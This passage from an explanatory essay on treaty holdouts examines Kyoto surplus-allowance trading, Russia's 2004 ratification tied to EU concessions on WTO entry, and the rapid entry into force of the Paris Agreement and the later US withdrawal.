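The Czech Republic made a third of the sales, followed by Estonia and Ukraine. Japanese companies bought 37 per cent of the total, and the governments of Japan and Spain were the next largest buyers. At an average price of about €9, all the sales would have raised less than €3 billion over four years, compared with the $14.4 billion a year that the former Soviet states could once have expected.

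Buyers did not want to be seen paying for allowances that represented no effort, so in every known deal the seller promised to spend the money on cutting emissions or on other environmental projects. These arrangements were called green investment schemes, an idea Russia had proposed in 2000. The schemes had no common rules, so their value depended on what each contract required and whether the seller complied. As prices fell, some sellers said the revenue would soon be too small to pay for any credible project.

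Russia, which had the largest surplus, does not appear among the main sellers. Point Carbon thought Russia was unlikely to sell any of it before the period ended, for domestic political reasons. Russia did earn something from individual projects, such as a 2005 agreement in which Denmark agreed to invest €20 million in modernising two Russian power plants in return for credits from the lower emissions. Ukraine made two deals in 2009, but lost buyers after political scandals and a five-month suspension for irregularities in its emissions reports.

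There were also few buyers left. The recession had cut their emissions, companies in the EU's trading system could not use Kyoto allowances directly, and Canada withdrew from the Protocol in 2011 with an estimated shortfall of 502 million tonnes. Point Carbon estimated the remaining shortfalls at 11.5 million tonnes and the unsold surplus at 13.1 billion tonnes, of which Russia held 45 per cent and Ukraine 20 per cent.

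Countries could carry ordinary allowances over into a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but could trade them only if they accepted a new target. Russia refused to accept one. Bellona (2011) criticised this decision, arguing that a new target would have put no foreseeable strain on the Russian economy. Under the rules in force in 2012, the refusal left Russia with 5.9 billion allowances it could not sell after the first period. Other countries' leftover allowances were hardly more valuable, because Point Carbon expected a surplus of 3.6 billion in the second period even if nobody carried any over.

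### Inducement or accident

There is evidence that the surplus was a deliberate payment for joining the treaty, and also evidence that it was an unintended result of choosing 1990 as the base year.

Governments had already used 1990 as their reference year in the 1992 climate convention, when nobody could know how far emissions in the former Soviet Union would fall. But by 1996 greenhouse gas emissions in the post-communist countries were 20 to 46 per cent below base-year levels, so the negotiators at Kyoto knew roughly how large a surplus of allowances they were granting. Some post-communist countries also obtained earlier base years, from before their emissions began to fall. Poland used 1988, so its target of a 6 per cent cut allowed it to emit 15.5 per cent more than it had in 1990.

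Russia's target was also more generous than most. If it had accepted an 8 per cent cut, as most other post-communist countries did, it would have received 243 million fewer allowances a year. At 1999 emissions, that would have reduced its annual surplus from 1,155 million to about 912 million. Roughly four-fifths of the surplus therefore came from the base year and one-fifth from the lenient target.

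Neither part can have been given in exchange for an indispensable ratification, because in 1997 the other states could still have met the threshold without Russia. The future buyers also had reasons to accept the surplus. In Löschel and Zhang's model, trading cuts the United States' yearly cost of Kyoto from $31.3 billion to $15.9 billion. Russia probably did not feel it owed a ratification in return. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya suggest that Russians regarded income from the surplus as compensation for a humiliating economic decline.

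Russia's extra forest credit at Marrakesh looks much more like an inducement. By then the other governments could not do without Russia, and they reopened a finished agreement for its benefit. The rest of the forest credits are harder to interpret. Canada and New Zealand, neither of which was indispensable, gained more percentage points than Russia or Japan. Negotiating in the same group as Russia and Japan may have helped them, and the credits also depended on each country's forests and farmland.

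One advantage of paying in allowances was that only a party to the Protocol could trade them, so Russia could not take the money and then refuse to ratify. But even with the larger forest credit, Russia waited another three years to ratify.

### The cost to the climate

When a country sells a surplus allowance, the buyer can emit one more tonne while the seller emits no less. Suppose the other governments want to give a holdout €1 billion. Paying in cash leaves emissions unchanged, but paying in surplus allowances worth €10 each takes 100 million allowances, and emissions rise by 100 million tonnes once buyers use them. At a price of €2, the same payment takes 500 million allowances. A green investment scheme can offset part of this increase if it pays for cuts that would not have happened anyway.

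Forecasts from 2001 and 2002 were bleak about the Protocol's effect on emissions. Löschel and Zhang calculated that, without the United States, the remaining countries would have had to cut 1,093 million tonnes in 2010 if there were no trading, and nothing if surplus allowances were traded freely. Böhringer expected the Protocol to have no environmental effect and called it a "symbolic treaty", though he thought it might make later agreements easier. In these models, emissions are lower if sellers restrict supply to raise the price, because buyers then have to make some of the cuts themselves.

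The actual damage between 2008 and 2012 was much smaller, because countries sold so little. Even if all 314 million allowances replaced real cuts, they raised emissions by only about 63 million tonnes a year. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final data and found that the participating countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Surplus allowances accounted for about 2.2 billion of this, so the countries would have met their joint target without them. The rules on forests and land use accounted for another 0.4 billion. On these figures, the countries would have narrowly missed the target with neither.

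The larger risk was that countries would use the unsold allowances later. These 13.1 billion allowances equalled more than a quarter of the emissions Point Carbon expected from countries in the second period between 2013 and 2020. It warned that any later target would lose much of its effect unless it took them into account. Governments could have removed the risk by making surplus allowances expire in 2012, but that would have made them a weaker inducement. In the first phase of the EU's trading system, where companies could not save allowances for later, the price fell from about €30 to almost nothing once it was clear there were too many.

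## Russia's ratification of Kyoto, 2001 to 2004

After winning its larger forest credit at Marrakesh in November 2001, Russia took three more years to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. During that time Russian officials promised ratification, denied that Russia had any economic reason to ratify, and contradicted one another in public. Russia deposited its instrument of ratification six months after the European Union accepted easier terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia appears to have traded ratification for those terms, though the EU might have accepted them anyway.

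### Mixed signals from Moscow

In October 2001 Russia and the EU announced that they would work together toward early ratification. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom 2007) reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told his cabinet in April 2002 that Russia should ratify. That September he promised ratification at a UN summit in Johannesburg. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya record that a deputy economics minister, Mukhamed Tsikanov, said at the same summit that Russia had no economic interest in the Protocol but still planned to ratify it.

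Russia had still not decided whether to ratify in March 2003, when the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, visited Moscow with the Greek and Italian environment ministers to press for a decision. In July, according to European Sources Online, the environment ministers of the EU and of the countries about to join it made a joint appeal. DW's *Russia Wavers on Ratification of Kyoto Protocol* (2003) reported that on 25 September a Russian deputy prime minister said there was "no strict timetable".

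Four days later Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow that would have been the first meeting of the Protocol's parties if Russia had ratified in time. He gave no date for ratification and said Russia would decide according to its national interests. He also joked that Russians would spend less on fur coats in a warmer climate, though he acknowledged the danger of droughts and floods.

On 2 December Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, said that Russia could not ratify the Protocol in its current form. Bellona reported that within two days Tsikanov said Russia was moving toward ratification. Sawin's *Russia agonizes over the Kyoto Protocol* reports that two weeks later a deputy foreign minister said Russia was already adapting its laws to the treaty.

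### Illarionov's campaign

Illarionov attacked the Protocol in interviews, at conferences and in an economics journal, and compared it to the gulag and to Auschwitz. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, his arguments included that nobody would buy Russia's surplus allowances without the United States, that China and India would gain an unfair advantage because they had no emissions limits, and that global warming might even benefit Russia.

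His main argument was that the protocol would restrict economic growth. He claimed that each 1 per cent of growth raised carbon dioxide emissions by 2 per cent, so Russia would soon have to buy allowances or stop growing. In August 2004 his institute calculated that keeping emissions below their 1990 level until 2012 would limit growth to 1.25 per cent a year.

The available figures already contradicted Illarionov. Russia's economy grew by 30 per cent between 1998 and 2003. At the rate he assumed, emissions would have risen by about 60 per cent, almost back to the 1990 level. In 2004 they were still 30 per cent below it. Economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, estimated that even if the economy doubled by 2012, Russia would emit only 86 per cent of what Kyoto allowed.

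Yuri Izrael, Russia's leading climatologist, also sided with Illarionov. He oversaw a Russian Academy of Sciences report that denied the Protocol's scientific validity, and he asked Putin to revoke Russia's signature. But more than 250 members of the academy signed a petition supporting ratification.

Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think this hostility was very likely part of a strategy to win trade concessions. They cite European Commissioner Günter Verheugen, who told a German parliamentary committee in January 2004 that Russia seemed to want a political package in which it would ratify in return for easier terms for WTO entry.

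Illarionov probably meant what he said, since he kept attacking the Protocol after Russia had ratified it, when his opposition could no longer win concessions. Most economists expected Russia to gain from Kyoto, so a threat to stay out was hard to believe. But Putin gave other governments a reason to fear a refusal by keeping Illarionov as his chief economic adviser and letting him speak freely. Henry and Sundstrom also conclude that Putin tolerated the critics to preserve uncertainty and obtain inducements.

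### The trade deal of 21 May 2004

A country that wants to join the WTO must negotiate a separate agreement with every member that asks for one. For Russia, the most important of these members was the EU, which accounted for over half of its trade. The EU could therefore hold up Russia's accession, while Russia could keep the Kyoto Protocol, which the EU wanted, from entering into force.

The main dispute over Russia's entry into the WTO was about natural gas. Russian factories paid about a quarter of the price at which Russia exported gas to Europe, and the EU argued that this gave Russian metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. In October 2003 the EU set six conditions for Russia's entry, all of them about opening up the energy market. The Economist (2004) reported that the EU's original target was for Russian industry to pay the export price.

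In April 2004, the economist Anders Åslund proposed in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* that Russia ratify Kyoto and raise its domestic gas prices by about 20 per cent a year for five to six years, and that the EU accept this in place of its larger demands. Six weeks later, the two sides agreed to a similar deal with a smaller price increase.

| Gas price for Russian industry | Dollars per 1,000 cubic metres |
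|---|---|
| Actual price in early 2004 | 27–28 |
| Original EU target | Over 100 |
| Åslund's compromise, after five to six years | About 68–82 |
| Agreed for 2006 | 37–42 |
| Agreed for 2010 | 49–57 |

The agreed prices required increases of roughly 10 to 13 per cent a year, little more than half of what Åslund had proposed. The European Commission's statement, reproduced in *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), described them as "in line with Russia's own energy strategy", so Russia had promised the EU roughly what it already planned to do.

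Russia also agreed to limit its average tariff on industrial goods to 7.6 per cent, to open many service industries to foreign firms, and to reform by 2013 the charges that European airlines paid to fly over Siberia. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reports that Russia offered independent companies access to its pipelines but kept the export monopoly of the state-dominated gas company Gazprom. European banks and insurers did not get the right to open branches freely. Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, admitted that the EU had not got what it wanted.

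At the press conference that followed, Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO and that this "could not but have helped Moscow's positive attitude" to ratifying Kyoto, according to the translation published by Business Recorder. He promised to speed up the process but would not guarantee the result, because "ratification is not an issue for the president but for parliament". He also said Russia still had concerns about its obligations.

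Putin's party controlled the Duma, so his claim that he needed parliament's approval was much less convincing than an American president's similar claim about the Senate. It mainly allowed him to secure the trade deal without committing to a ratification date.

Putin denied that there was a formal exchange, and EU officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. But that same month Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Russia's envoy to the EU, had said that ratification would depend on whether others satisfied Russia's interests in other areas, and gave the WTO as an example.

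### From the summit to entry into force

Russia did not ratify immediately. Vadim Novikov, a Moscow analyst, told VOA he was surprised the EU had not insisted on immediate ratification. The EU had signed its side of the bargain and had to trust Putin to ratify.

Vladimir Kotov argued in *The EU-Russia Ratification Deal* (2004) that the informal compromise strengthened the Protocol's supporters in Russia and made ratification more likely, but also created risks they had not yet recognised. One was that ratification could now suffer if the trade negotiations went wrong, and Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and others.

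The cabinet approved the Protocol on 30 September 2004, according to CORDIS's *EU hails Russia's Kyoto decision*. Illarionov complained that the decision was political and would harm the country. DW's *Duma Set to Vote on Kyoto* (2004) reported that the speaker of the Duma had called for adoption without conditions. On 22 October, deputies voted 334 to 73 in favour, with two abstentions. The upper house agreed, Putin signed the law on 4 November, and Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on 18 November. The Protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

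### Whether the EU would have given way anyway

If Russia was holding out for trade concessions, we would expect it to delay ratification while the trade talks were open and move toward it once the EU had conceded something. Russia did both, although its cabinet took four months after the summit to decide. But the EU made its concession in exchange for ratification only if it would otherwise have insisted on more.

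The EU would probably have retreated on gas anyway. Åslund, who wanted a deal, considered its demand legally shaky. Gas is costly to transport, so it had no single world price, and the EU had not opened its own gas market. By 13 May, eight days before the summit, the EU had stopped insisting on the export price, at least in public. Lamy's spokeswoman told European Voice (2004) that day that it wanted prices high enough to cover "cost of production and a minimum profit margin".

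The negotiators were also close to agreement. On 5 April, Russia's chief trade negotiator predicted an informal deal on gas by the end of May (The Daily Star, *Russia close to resolving key WTO dispute with EU*, 2004). In mid-May, both sides reported substantial progress, including on energy (DW, *EU and Russia Close To Agreement on WTO*, 2004). The EU had its own reason to finish the talks, because it wanted Russia to follow the WTO's rules. In April, Commission President Romano Prodi called Russian membership a "priority" (Agence Europe, *Mr Prodi forecasts Russian membership of WTO by end of year*, 2004).

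However, all this evidence dates from April and May 2004. In January, Verheugen had described Russia's hopes for a package, so the EU already knew that a softer position on gas might help to secure Kyoto. Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped demanding world-market gas prices. Henry and Sundstrom do not say when this happened. If it was before the EU softened its public position, the timing supports the idea of an exchange, but if it was afterwards, Golub's group was only passing on an offer the EU had already made in substance.

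The EU would probably have given up on export-price parity eventually. Kyoto may have brought the deal forward, and perhaps let Russia raise prices more slowly than it would otherwise have accepted. The best evidence would be the Commission's internal negotiating positions from late 2003 and early 2004.

The EU was already half-willing to concede on energy prices, so it gave up little by doing so to secure a treaty it badly wanted. The concession mattered a good deal to Russia, whose government considered low energy prices a natural advantage.

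### Other reasons for ratifying when it did

Russia ratified Kyoto in 2004, after the expected income from its surplus allowances had fallen, and was then slow to prepare to sell them. Henry and Sundstrom cite estimates from 2001 of between 4 and 35 billion dollars a year. By 2004, without the United States as a buyer, a consultancy's estimate was between 150 million and 2 billion dollars a year. The timing and the slow preparation suggest that income was not Russia's main reason for ratifying.

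*Russia* (Buchner and Dall'Olio, 2004) quotes Tsikanov as saying in 2002 that Russia was "losing economic reasons to ratify" because of the American position. Lower expected income therefore helps explain Russia's hesitation but not its eventual decision to ratify. Russia was also slow to prepare after ratification. It submitted its first full emissions inventory only in early 2007, later than any other Annex I country, and adopted rules for foreign investment in emission-reduction projects that May.

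More evidence supports the view that Russia ratified because it wanted a better reputation abroad. Shortly before ratification, the economics minister, German Gref, said that the Kremlin saw it mainly as a symbolic gesture to improve Russia's image. Jacques Chirac and other European leaders had repeatedly raised ratification with Putin, and relations with Washington had cooled over the war in Iraq.

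But a government that cared mostly about its image would have ratified in time for Johannesburg in 2002 or the Moscow conference in 2003, when ratification would have drawn worldwide attention. Putin let both occasions pass. Henry and Sundstrom acknowledge this and argue that reputation and a side payment worked together. In their account, Putin wanted to be seen as a reliable European partner, but he waited because he might win a concession on the WTO.

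Their explanation fits the dates better than reputation alone does, but it is harder to disprove, since almost any delay could reflect a wish for more concessions and almost any ratification a concern for image. It is based partly on 14 interviews in Moscow and Washington, many with campaigners and officials who had worked for ratification and knew the debate well but did not make the decision.

Another explanation credits the EU with organising inducements. Siddi (2021), in *A Green Revolution?*, writes that the EU secured enough followers for Kyoto to enter into force after the American withdrawal. If the EU had planned this from the start, its environment and trade officials should have been working together in 2003, but they did not appear to be. Wallström and the environment ministers urged Russia to ratify but offered nothing obvious in return, while the trade negotiators added energy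 conditions that made a deal harder.

The idea of linking Kyoto ratification to WTO entry seems to have come largely from outside the EU. A campaigner at the Russian branch of WWF told Eurasia Daily Monitor that Gref's ministry had wanted to use Kyoto as a bargaining chip to speed up WTO entry. Agence Europe (2004) reported that as late as 13 May 2004, seven Green candidates for the European Parliament wrote to the Commission urging it to use the trade talks to obtain ratification, evidently doubting that it was already doing so. The EU kept the Protocol alive and eventually found terms that Russia accepted, but it seems to have been responding to Russian bargaining more than carrying out a plan of its own.

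Domestic politics might also account for the delay. Nationalists objected to selling Russia's "clean air", the oil company Yukos and the mining company Norilsk Nickel opposed the treaty, and a parliamentary election was due in December 2003. Eurasia Daily Monitor argues that sending the Protocol to the Duma before the election would have been risky. If the election was the main obstacle, ratification should have followed soon after Putin's party won, but it took another ten months.

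Domestic supporters and opponents of ratification were also fairly evenly matched. Gazprom, the electricity company UES and the aluminium producer Rusal wanted foreign investment under Kyoto and supported ratification. In a 2003 Greenpeace Russia survey that concentrated on remote towns, 81 per cent of respondents had never heard of the Protocol. Ministries disagreed, partly over which of them would manage the projects, but nearly all of them supported Putin's decision once he announced it. Buchner and Dall'Olio studied these groups in detail and still confirm the president's key role. Domestic politics therefore explains why Putin was free to choose when to ratify. It may also explain why he did not choose 2003, but it does not explain why he chose 2004.

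The trade deal remains the best explanation for the timing of ratification, with Putin's wish for good relations with Europe as a second motive.

### What delay and ambiguity achieved

Russia had little to lose by delaying at first, because Kyoto's limits applied only from 2008 and it expected to stay well below its own. The other governments had more reason to hurry, because they had to plan emission cuts or allowance purchases without knowing whether the treaty would ever bind them.

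Russia's contradictory statements made its delay more effective. A firm refusal might have led the other parties to give up on the Protocol and make different arrangements, and a firm promise would have given away Russia's bargaining position. Kasyanov's promises of ratification gave European governments enough hope to keep negotiating, while Illarionov's denunciations left them uncertain enough to consider concessions. Putin only had to leave the disagreement unresolved, and it is hard to tell how much of the confusion he intended.

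The tactic also meant that Russia's ministries made few preparations for carrying out the treaty, because nobody knew whether Russia would ratify it. A 2003 study cited by Henry and Sundstrom ranked Russia third among 13 Eastern European countries for the potential of its emission-reduction projects but tenth for its institutions' ability to handle them. Japanese officials later said they would rather buy allowances from Ukraine, which had better emissions accounts.

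Russia also bargained from a weak position. Euromoney's *EU clears path to WTO accession* notes that Russia had lost the prospect of American support for its WTO application after opposing the invasion of Iraq, and describes Kyoto as its only remaining leverage. Russia needed the EU's agreement at least as much as the EU needed Russia to ratify Kyoto, which limited what it could demand. Its gains were modest for a state whose ratification was indispensable. It got a forest credit of little immediate value and favourable terms on gas, some of which it might have obtained without Kyoto.

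Russia did not get WTO membership itself, because the EU could not grant that alone. Lamy thought accession unlikely before 2006, according to Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004). Russia did not join until August 2012, nearly eight years after giving up its veto over Kyoto.

Russia could hardly have kept its veto until it joined the WTO. If the other governments had decided to make their cuts without the Protocol, or had abandoned them, Russia would have had nothing left to bargain with. Even if they had waited and Russia had deposited its instrument of ratification on the day it joined, Kyoto would have entered into force in November 2012, about six weeks before its first set of emission limits expired.

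## The Paris Agreement: how a treaty entered into force in under a year

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after governments adopted it on 12 December 2015. The Kyoto Protocol, whose threshold has similar wording, took more than seven years. India and Poland tried to get something in return for ratifying the Paris Agreement, but neither could have delayed it for long and neither got much.

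### From April to November 2016

The agreement opened for signature in New York on 22 April 2016, and 174 states and the EU signed it that day. Fifteen countries also deposited their instruments of ratification. These fifteen made up more than a quarter of the 55 parties required, but they produced almost no emissions.

| Date in 2016 | Who joined | Parties so far | Share of emissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
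| 22 April | 15 countries, mostly small island states | 15 | Under 0.1 |
| 3 September | China and the United States | 26 | 39.1 |
| 21 September | 31 countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina | 60 | Over 47.5 |
| 2 October | India | 62 | 51.9 |
| 4 October | New Zealand | 63 | 52.1 |
| 5 October | The EU, seven of its members, Canada, Bolivia and Nepal | 74 | 58.8 |

The running totals include countries that joined between these dates. The figures for 4 and 5 October come from IISD (2016), an environmental research institute, and from Harvey (2016), in *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Paris climate agreement to take effect Nov 4* reported that a UN website still showed 56.87 per cent on the afternoon of 5 October. The difference between that figure and the 5 October total matches Canada's share, so the agreement met its threshold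 even without Canada.

Governments were in a hurry partly because the annual UN climate conference was due to open in Marrakesh on 7 November. GHG Management Institute's *Paris Agreement Ratification Update* explained that the agreement's governing body could hold its first meeting there if the agreement met its threshold by 7 October. Only parties to the agreement take decisions in that body, so a government that ratified late risked leaving the first decisions to others. Being late therefore carried a penalty, whereas in many bargaining models the last to join does best. The penalty was probably very small, because the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2016) supported letting every party to the climate convention help develop the detailed rules.

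### Why China and the United States joined together

On 3 September, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama in turn handed their instruments to UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon at a ceremony in Hangzhou, according to *Xi Jinping, President Barack Obama of US and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016). Both had signalled the move in advance.

The threshold alone could not assure China or the United States that the other would join, because the agreement could have entered into force with only one of them. If one had ratified first, it might have taken on obligations that its main rival avoided. A clause requiring both to ratify would have prevented this but given each a veto. By depositing their instruments together, they got much the same protection without such a clause. Either could still have backed out at the last minute, but only in front of the other president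 and the Secretary-General.

The joint deposit also made it harder for the remaining countries to block the agreement. To do so, countries with 45 per cent of global emissions had to stay out. Before the ceremony, that was less than half of the emissions of countries that had not yet joined, but afterwards it was almost three-quarters. The United Nations reported Ban as saying that another 29 countries with 16 per cent of emissions would be enough to bring the agreement into force.

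### Targets that governments set for themselves

Kyoto's negotiators agreed an emissions limit for each industrialised country, so a reluctant state could demand a looser one. When a country joins the Paris Agreement, the national plan it has already submitted becomes its official contribution. According to the UNFCCC, the country can strengthen this contribution but not weaken it.

This left the other governments with little to offer a holdout within the agreement, since the holdout could already set its own target. It also meant that joining imposed little burden, so a threat to stay out was hard to believe. Governments therefore ratified quickly partly because the agreement required so little of them. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) notes that global emissions have continued to rise each year.

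### How the negotiators avoided a Senate vote

The United States can join an international agreement by a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, lists three other ways: approval by a majority in both houses of Congress, authorisation under an existing agreement, and the president's own legal authority. The agreement is equally binding internationally whichever way is used.

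Werksman writes that the Obama administration expected a Republican Senate to reject a new climate treaty, so it worked for an agreement that the president could join on his own authority. Lawfare's *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* lists the legal grounds for this as the president's constitutional powers, existing laws such as the Clean Air Act, and the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, who would chair the Paris conference, had warned publicly that if the deal went to Congress, "they will refuse". Many Europeans had taken the Senate's objections before Kyoto for a bargaining tactic, but this time they helped design the treaty around them.

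The agreement could avoid a Senate vote only if it contained no new binding emission targets. But on the last day of the conference, the Americans found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets. Earlier drafts had said "should", which is not binding. The Week's *How a single word could've derailed the entire climate change pact* quotes US Secretary of State John Kerry: "We cannot do this and we will not do this." According to E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, the administration also feared that the word would entrench the division between rich and poor countries' duties.

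The argument lasted about 90 minutes. Kerry conferred with China's lead negotiator near the stage while other delegates talked among themselves on the floor. Fabius then listed the change among technical corrections, alongside fixes to misplaced commas, and approved it before anyone could object, according to ExchangeMonitor.

It is still unclear how "shall" got into the text. The chief US negotiator, Todd Stern, said it had not appeared in any earlier version and called it a mystery. But a negotiator for a group of developing countries told Third World Resurgence that the French had read the clause to his group beforehand. The group had accepted it as part of a balanced deal and was shocked when the Americans called it a mistake.

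The Americans had leverage at that moment because the conference adopted its text by consensus, not because of the entry-into-force threshold. The weaker wording applied to every developed country, so it harmed the agreement more than exempting only the United States would have.

Critics at the Heritage Foundation argued that Paris was in substance a treaty and needed the Senate's consent, and that the executive had promised in 1992 to submit any later agreement with emission targets and timetables to the Senate. The administration replied that the targets were not legally binding, which is why it mattered that Article 4.4 said "should" rather than "shall". Joining without the Senate's consent also made it easier for the next president to withdraw.

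### How the EU avoided waiting for its slowest members

The EU and its member states share responsibility for climate policy, so all of them had to join the agreement. They normally deposit their instruments together, but if they had done so this time, the EU would have had to wait for the Czech Republic, which did not ratify until October 2017.

At an extraordinary meeting on 30 September 2016, environment ministers agreed that the EU would deposit its instrument of ratification immediately, along with whichever members were ready. Agence Europe's *Unanimous agreement at Council for EU to ratify Paris Agreement next week* describes the procedure as unprecedented and not meant to set a precedent. Ministers feared that China and the United States were leaving the EU behind, according to *EU agrees to ratify Paris climate deal* (2016). The European Parliament approved ratification on 4 October.

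The EU and seven of its members deposited their instruments the next day. Those seven accounted for only 4.6 per cent of global emissions, compared with 12.1 per cent for all 28 members, but the agreement needed only another 2.9 percentage points to reach its emissions threshold.

Poland tried to use the EU's hurry to win concessions. Its environment minister, Jan Szyszko, wrote to his counterparts that Poland would consent only if the EU recognised the country's need for new coal plants and its past emissions reductions under Kyoto. Climate Home News' *Poland threatens EU plan to ratify UN climate deal* reports that he also wanted credit for carbon stored in forests and wooden buildings.

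Szyszko got a joint statement. It repeated a 2014 promise that EU leaders would re-examine the bloc's climate framework if necessary, and added a paragraph on taking account of each country's energy mix. Agence Europe calls these "marginal assurances". According to bne IntelliNews, he claimed success but could point only to "a gentleman's agreement". Poland ratified a week later.

Poland's position was weaker than it sounded, because the other EU governments could have outvoted it. They probably preferred to offer Poland some reassuring language and keep the appearance of unity.

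### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports and admit new members by consensus. In June 2016, China withheld its approval because India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest* reported the response of India's foreign ministry, which said that an early decision in India's favour "would have allowed us to move forward on the Paris Agreement".

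In September, at the G20 summit in Hangzhou, an Indian official said the country was not ready to ratify by the end of the year. Three weeks later Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would ratify on 2 October, Mahatma Gandhi's birthday, although it was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

The environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, told Gulf News that the two had never been linked. However, Business Standard's *Modi promises to ratify Paris Agreement on Oct 2* reports that the government had planned the link at the highest level, and the foreign ministry's statement is hard to explain otherwise. According to Business Standard, the government was counting on Obama wanting the agreement in force before he left office, and on this being impossible without India. India was right about Obama, but the ratifications in September and the EU's decision to speed up showed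 that the other parties could bring the agreement into force without India.

The threat was also hard to take seriously. Ayres argues in *India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Paris Climate Accord* that India hardly needed NSG membership to meet its climate target. The NSG had already exempted India from its trade restrictions in 2008, and nuclear power made up only about 4 per cent of the clean energy capacity India had promised. Ratification needed only the cabinet's approval, so the government could not plausibly blame parliament for a delay.

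The United States also could not have given India what it wanted, because it already supported India's membership and the obstacle was China. Climate Diplomacy suggests that India's reluctance was aimed at China, which wanted a successful summit. But China had no obvious reason to give up its position on nuclear policy for one more ratification of an agreement that was already close to entering into force. By contrast, when Russia linked Kyoto to its WTO application, the EU needed Russia's ratification and could grant much of what Russia wanted.

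### How long a refusal would have delayed the agreement

The actual ratification dates and emission shares make it possible to estimate how much each absence would have mattered.

| Who stays out | Threshold met in 2016 | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 October | 4 November |
| India | 7 October | 6 November |
| All EU members | 25 October | 24 November |
| India and all EU members | 1 November | 1 December |
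| The United States | 8 November | 8 December |
| China | 10 November | 10 December |

Without India, the agreement would have met its threshold two days later than it did, when Poland ratified, and would still have entered into force before the Marrakesh conference. India therefore had almost no holdout leverage.

These dates assume that every other country would have ratified when it did. That is doubtful, particularly in the last two rows, because the joint deposit encouraged others to hurry. If both China and the United States had stayed out, the agreement could not have entered into force without Russia, which did not join until October 2019.

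### Whether the US election caused the rush

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel the agreement, which gave other governments a reason to act before he could take office. There is little direct evidence that they acted for this reason. Obama's wish to secure his legacy would have given him a reason to hurry whoever won, and Ban wanted the agreement in force before his own term ended that December. *Trump unwittingly had a good effect on climate debate. Then India baulked*, a blog post by the columnist Rashmee, credits Trump's candidacy with uniting other countries, but it is an outside opinion and not an account from the governments involved.

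The timing does not settle the matter either, because the Marrakesh conference opened on 7 November and the election was the next day.

Early entry into force made it harder for a new president to leave. Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after that notice. Trump therefore could not complete a withdrawal under that article until 4 November 2020. If the agreement had not yet been in force when he took office, he could probably have taken back the American instrument immediately, much as Russia later revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty.

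For the agreement to be in force when the next US president took office on 20 January 2017, governments could have met the threshold as late as 21 December 2016, because the agreement would take effect 30 days later. They met it eleven weeks before that date. The deadline set by the November climate conference in Marrakesh explains the timing better than the US election does, although the election probably mattered to the Obama administration.

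### What early entry into force did not secure

The waiting period delayed the American withdrawal but did not prevent it. Trump gave notice on the first permitted day, and the United States left on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the agreement entered into force for the United States again 30 days later. The three-year waiting period had already passed when Trump gave notice for a second time on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, as the UN's *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) records.

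The agreement now has 194 parties. The United States is the only country to have left, and Iran, Libya and Yemen have never joined, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*.

The United States is also leaving the UNFCCC. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, effective a year later, according to the UN's *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). This could make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the UNFCCC can join. A future president would first have to rejoin the convention and might need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the negotiators had worked to avoid in 2015. Whether Trump can leave the convention without Congress is "a legal gray area", according to Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg's *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (2026).

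The American withdrawal does not threaten the agreement's legal existence. The remaining parties account for about 81 per cent of emissions on the list used for the threshold, well above the required 55 per cent. Even if withdrawals left fewer than 55 parties, the agreement would stay in force under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because nothing in the agreement provides otherwise. Article 55 covers only the number of parties, but a fall below the emissions threshold would not end the agreement either. Under Article 42, a treaty can end only on grounds found in its own text or in the Vienna Convention, and neither includes such a fall.

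A country that leaves can still make the agreement less effective. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier, even if all countries keep their promises. It attributed the increase to the formal US withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026).

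## Land purchase and sovereign debt: holdouts where money settles the matter

A developer who needs land from several owners can face a holdout, and so can a government that asks its bondholders to accept less than it owes them. In both markets the dispute is mostly about price, so researchers can measure what holdouts gain. Both markets also have remedies for holdouts. States already use some of these remedies in treaties but could not adopt others.

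### Why the last plot costs the most

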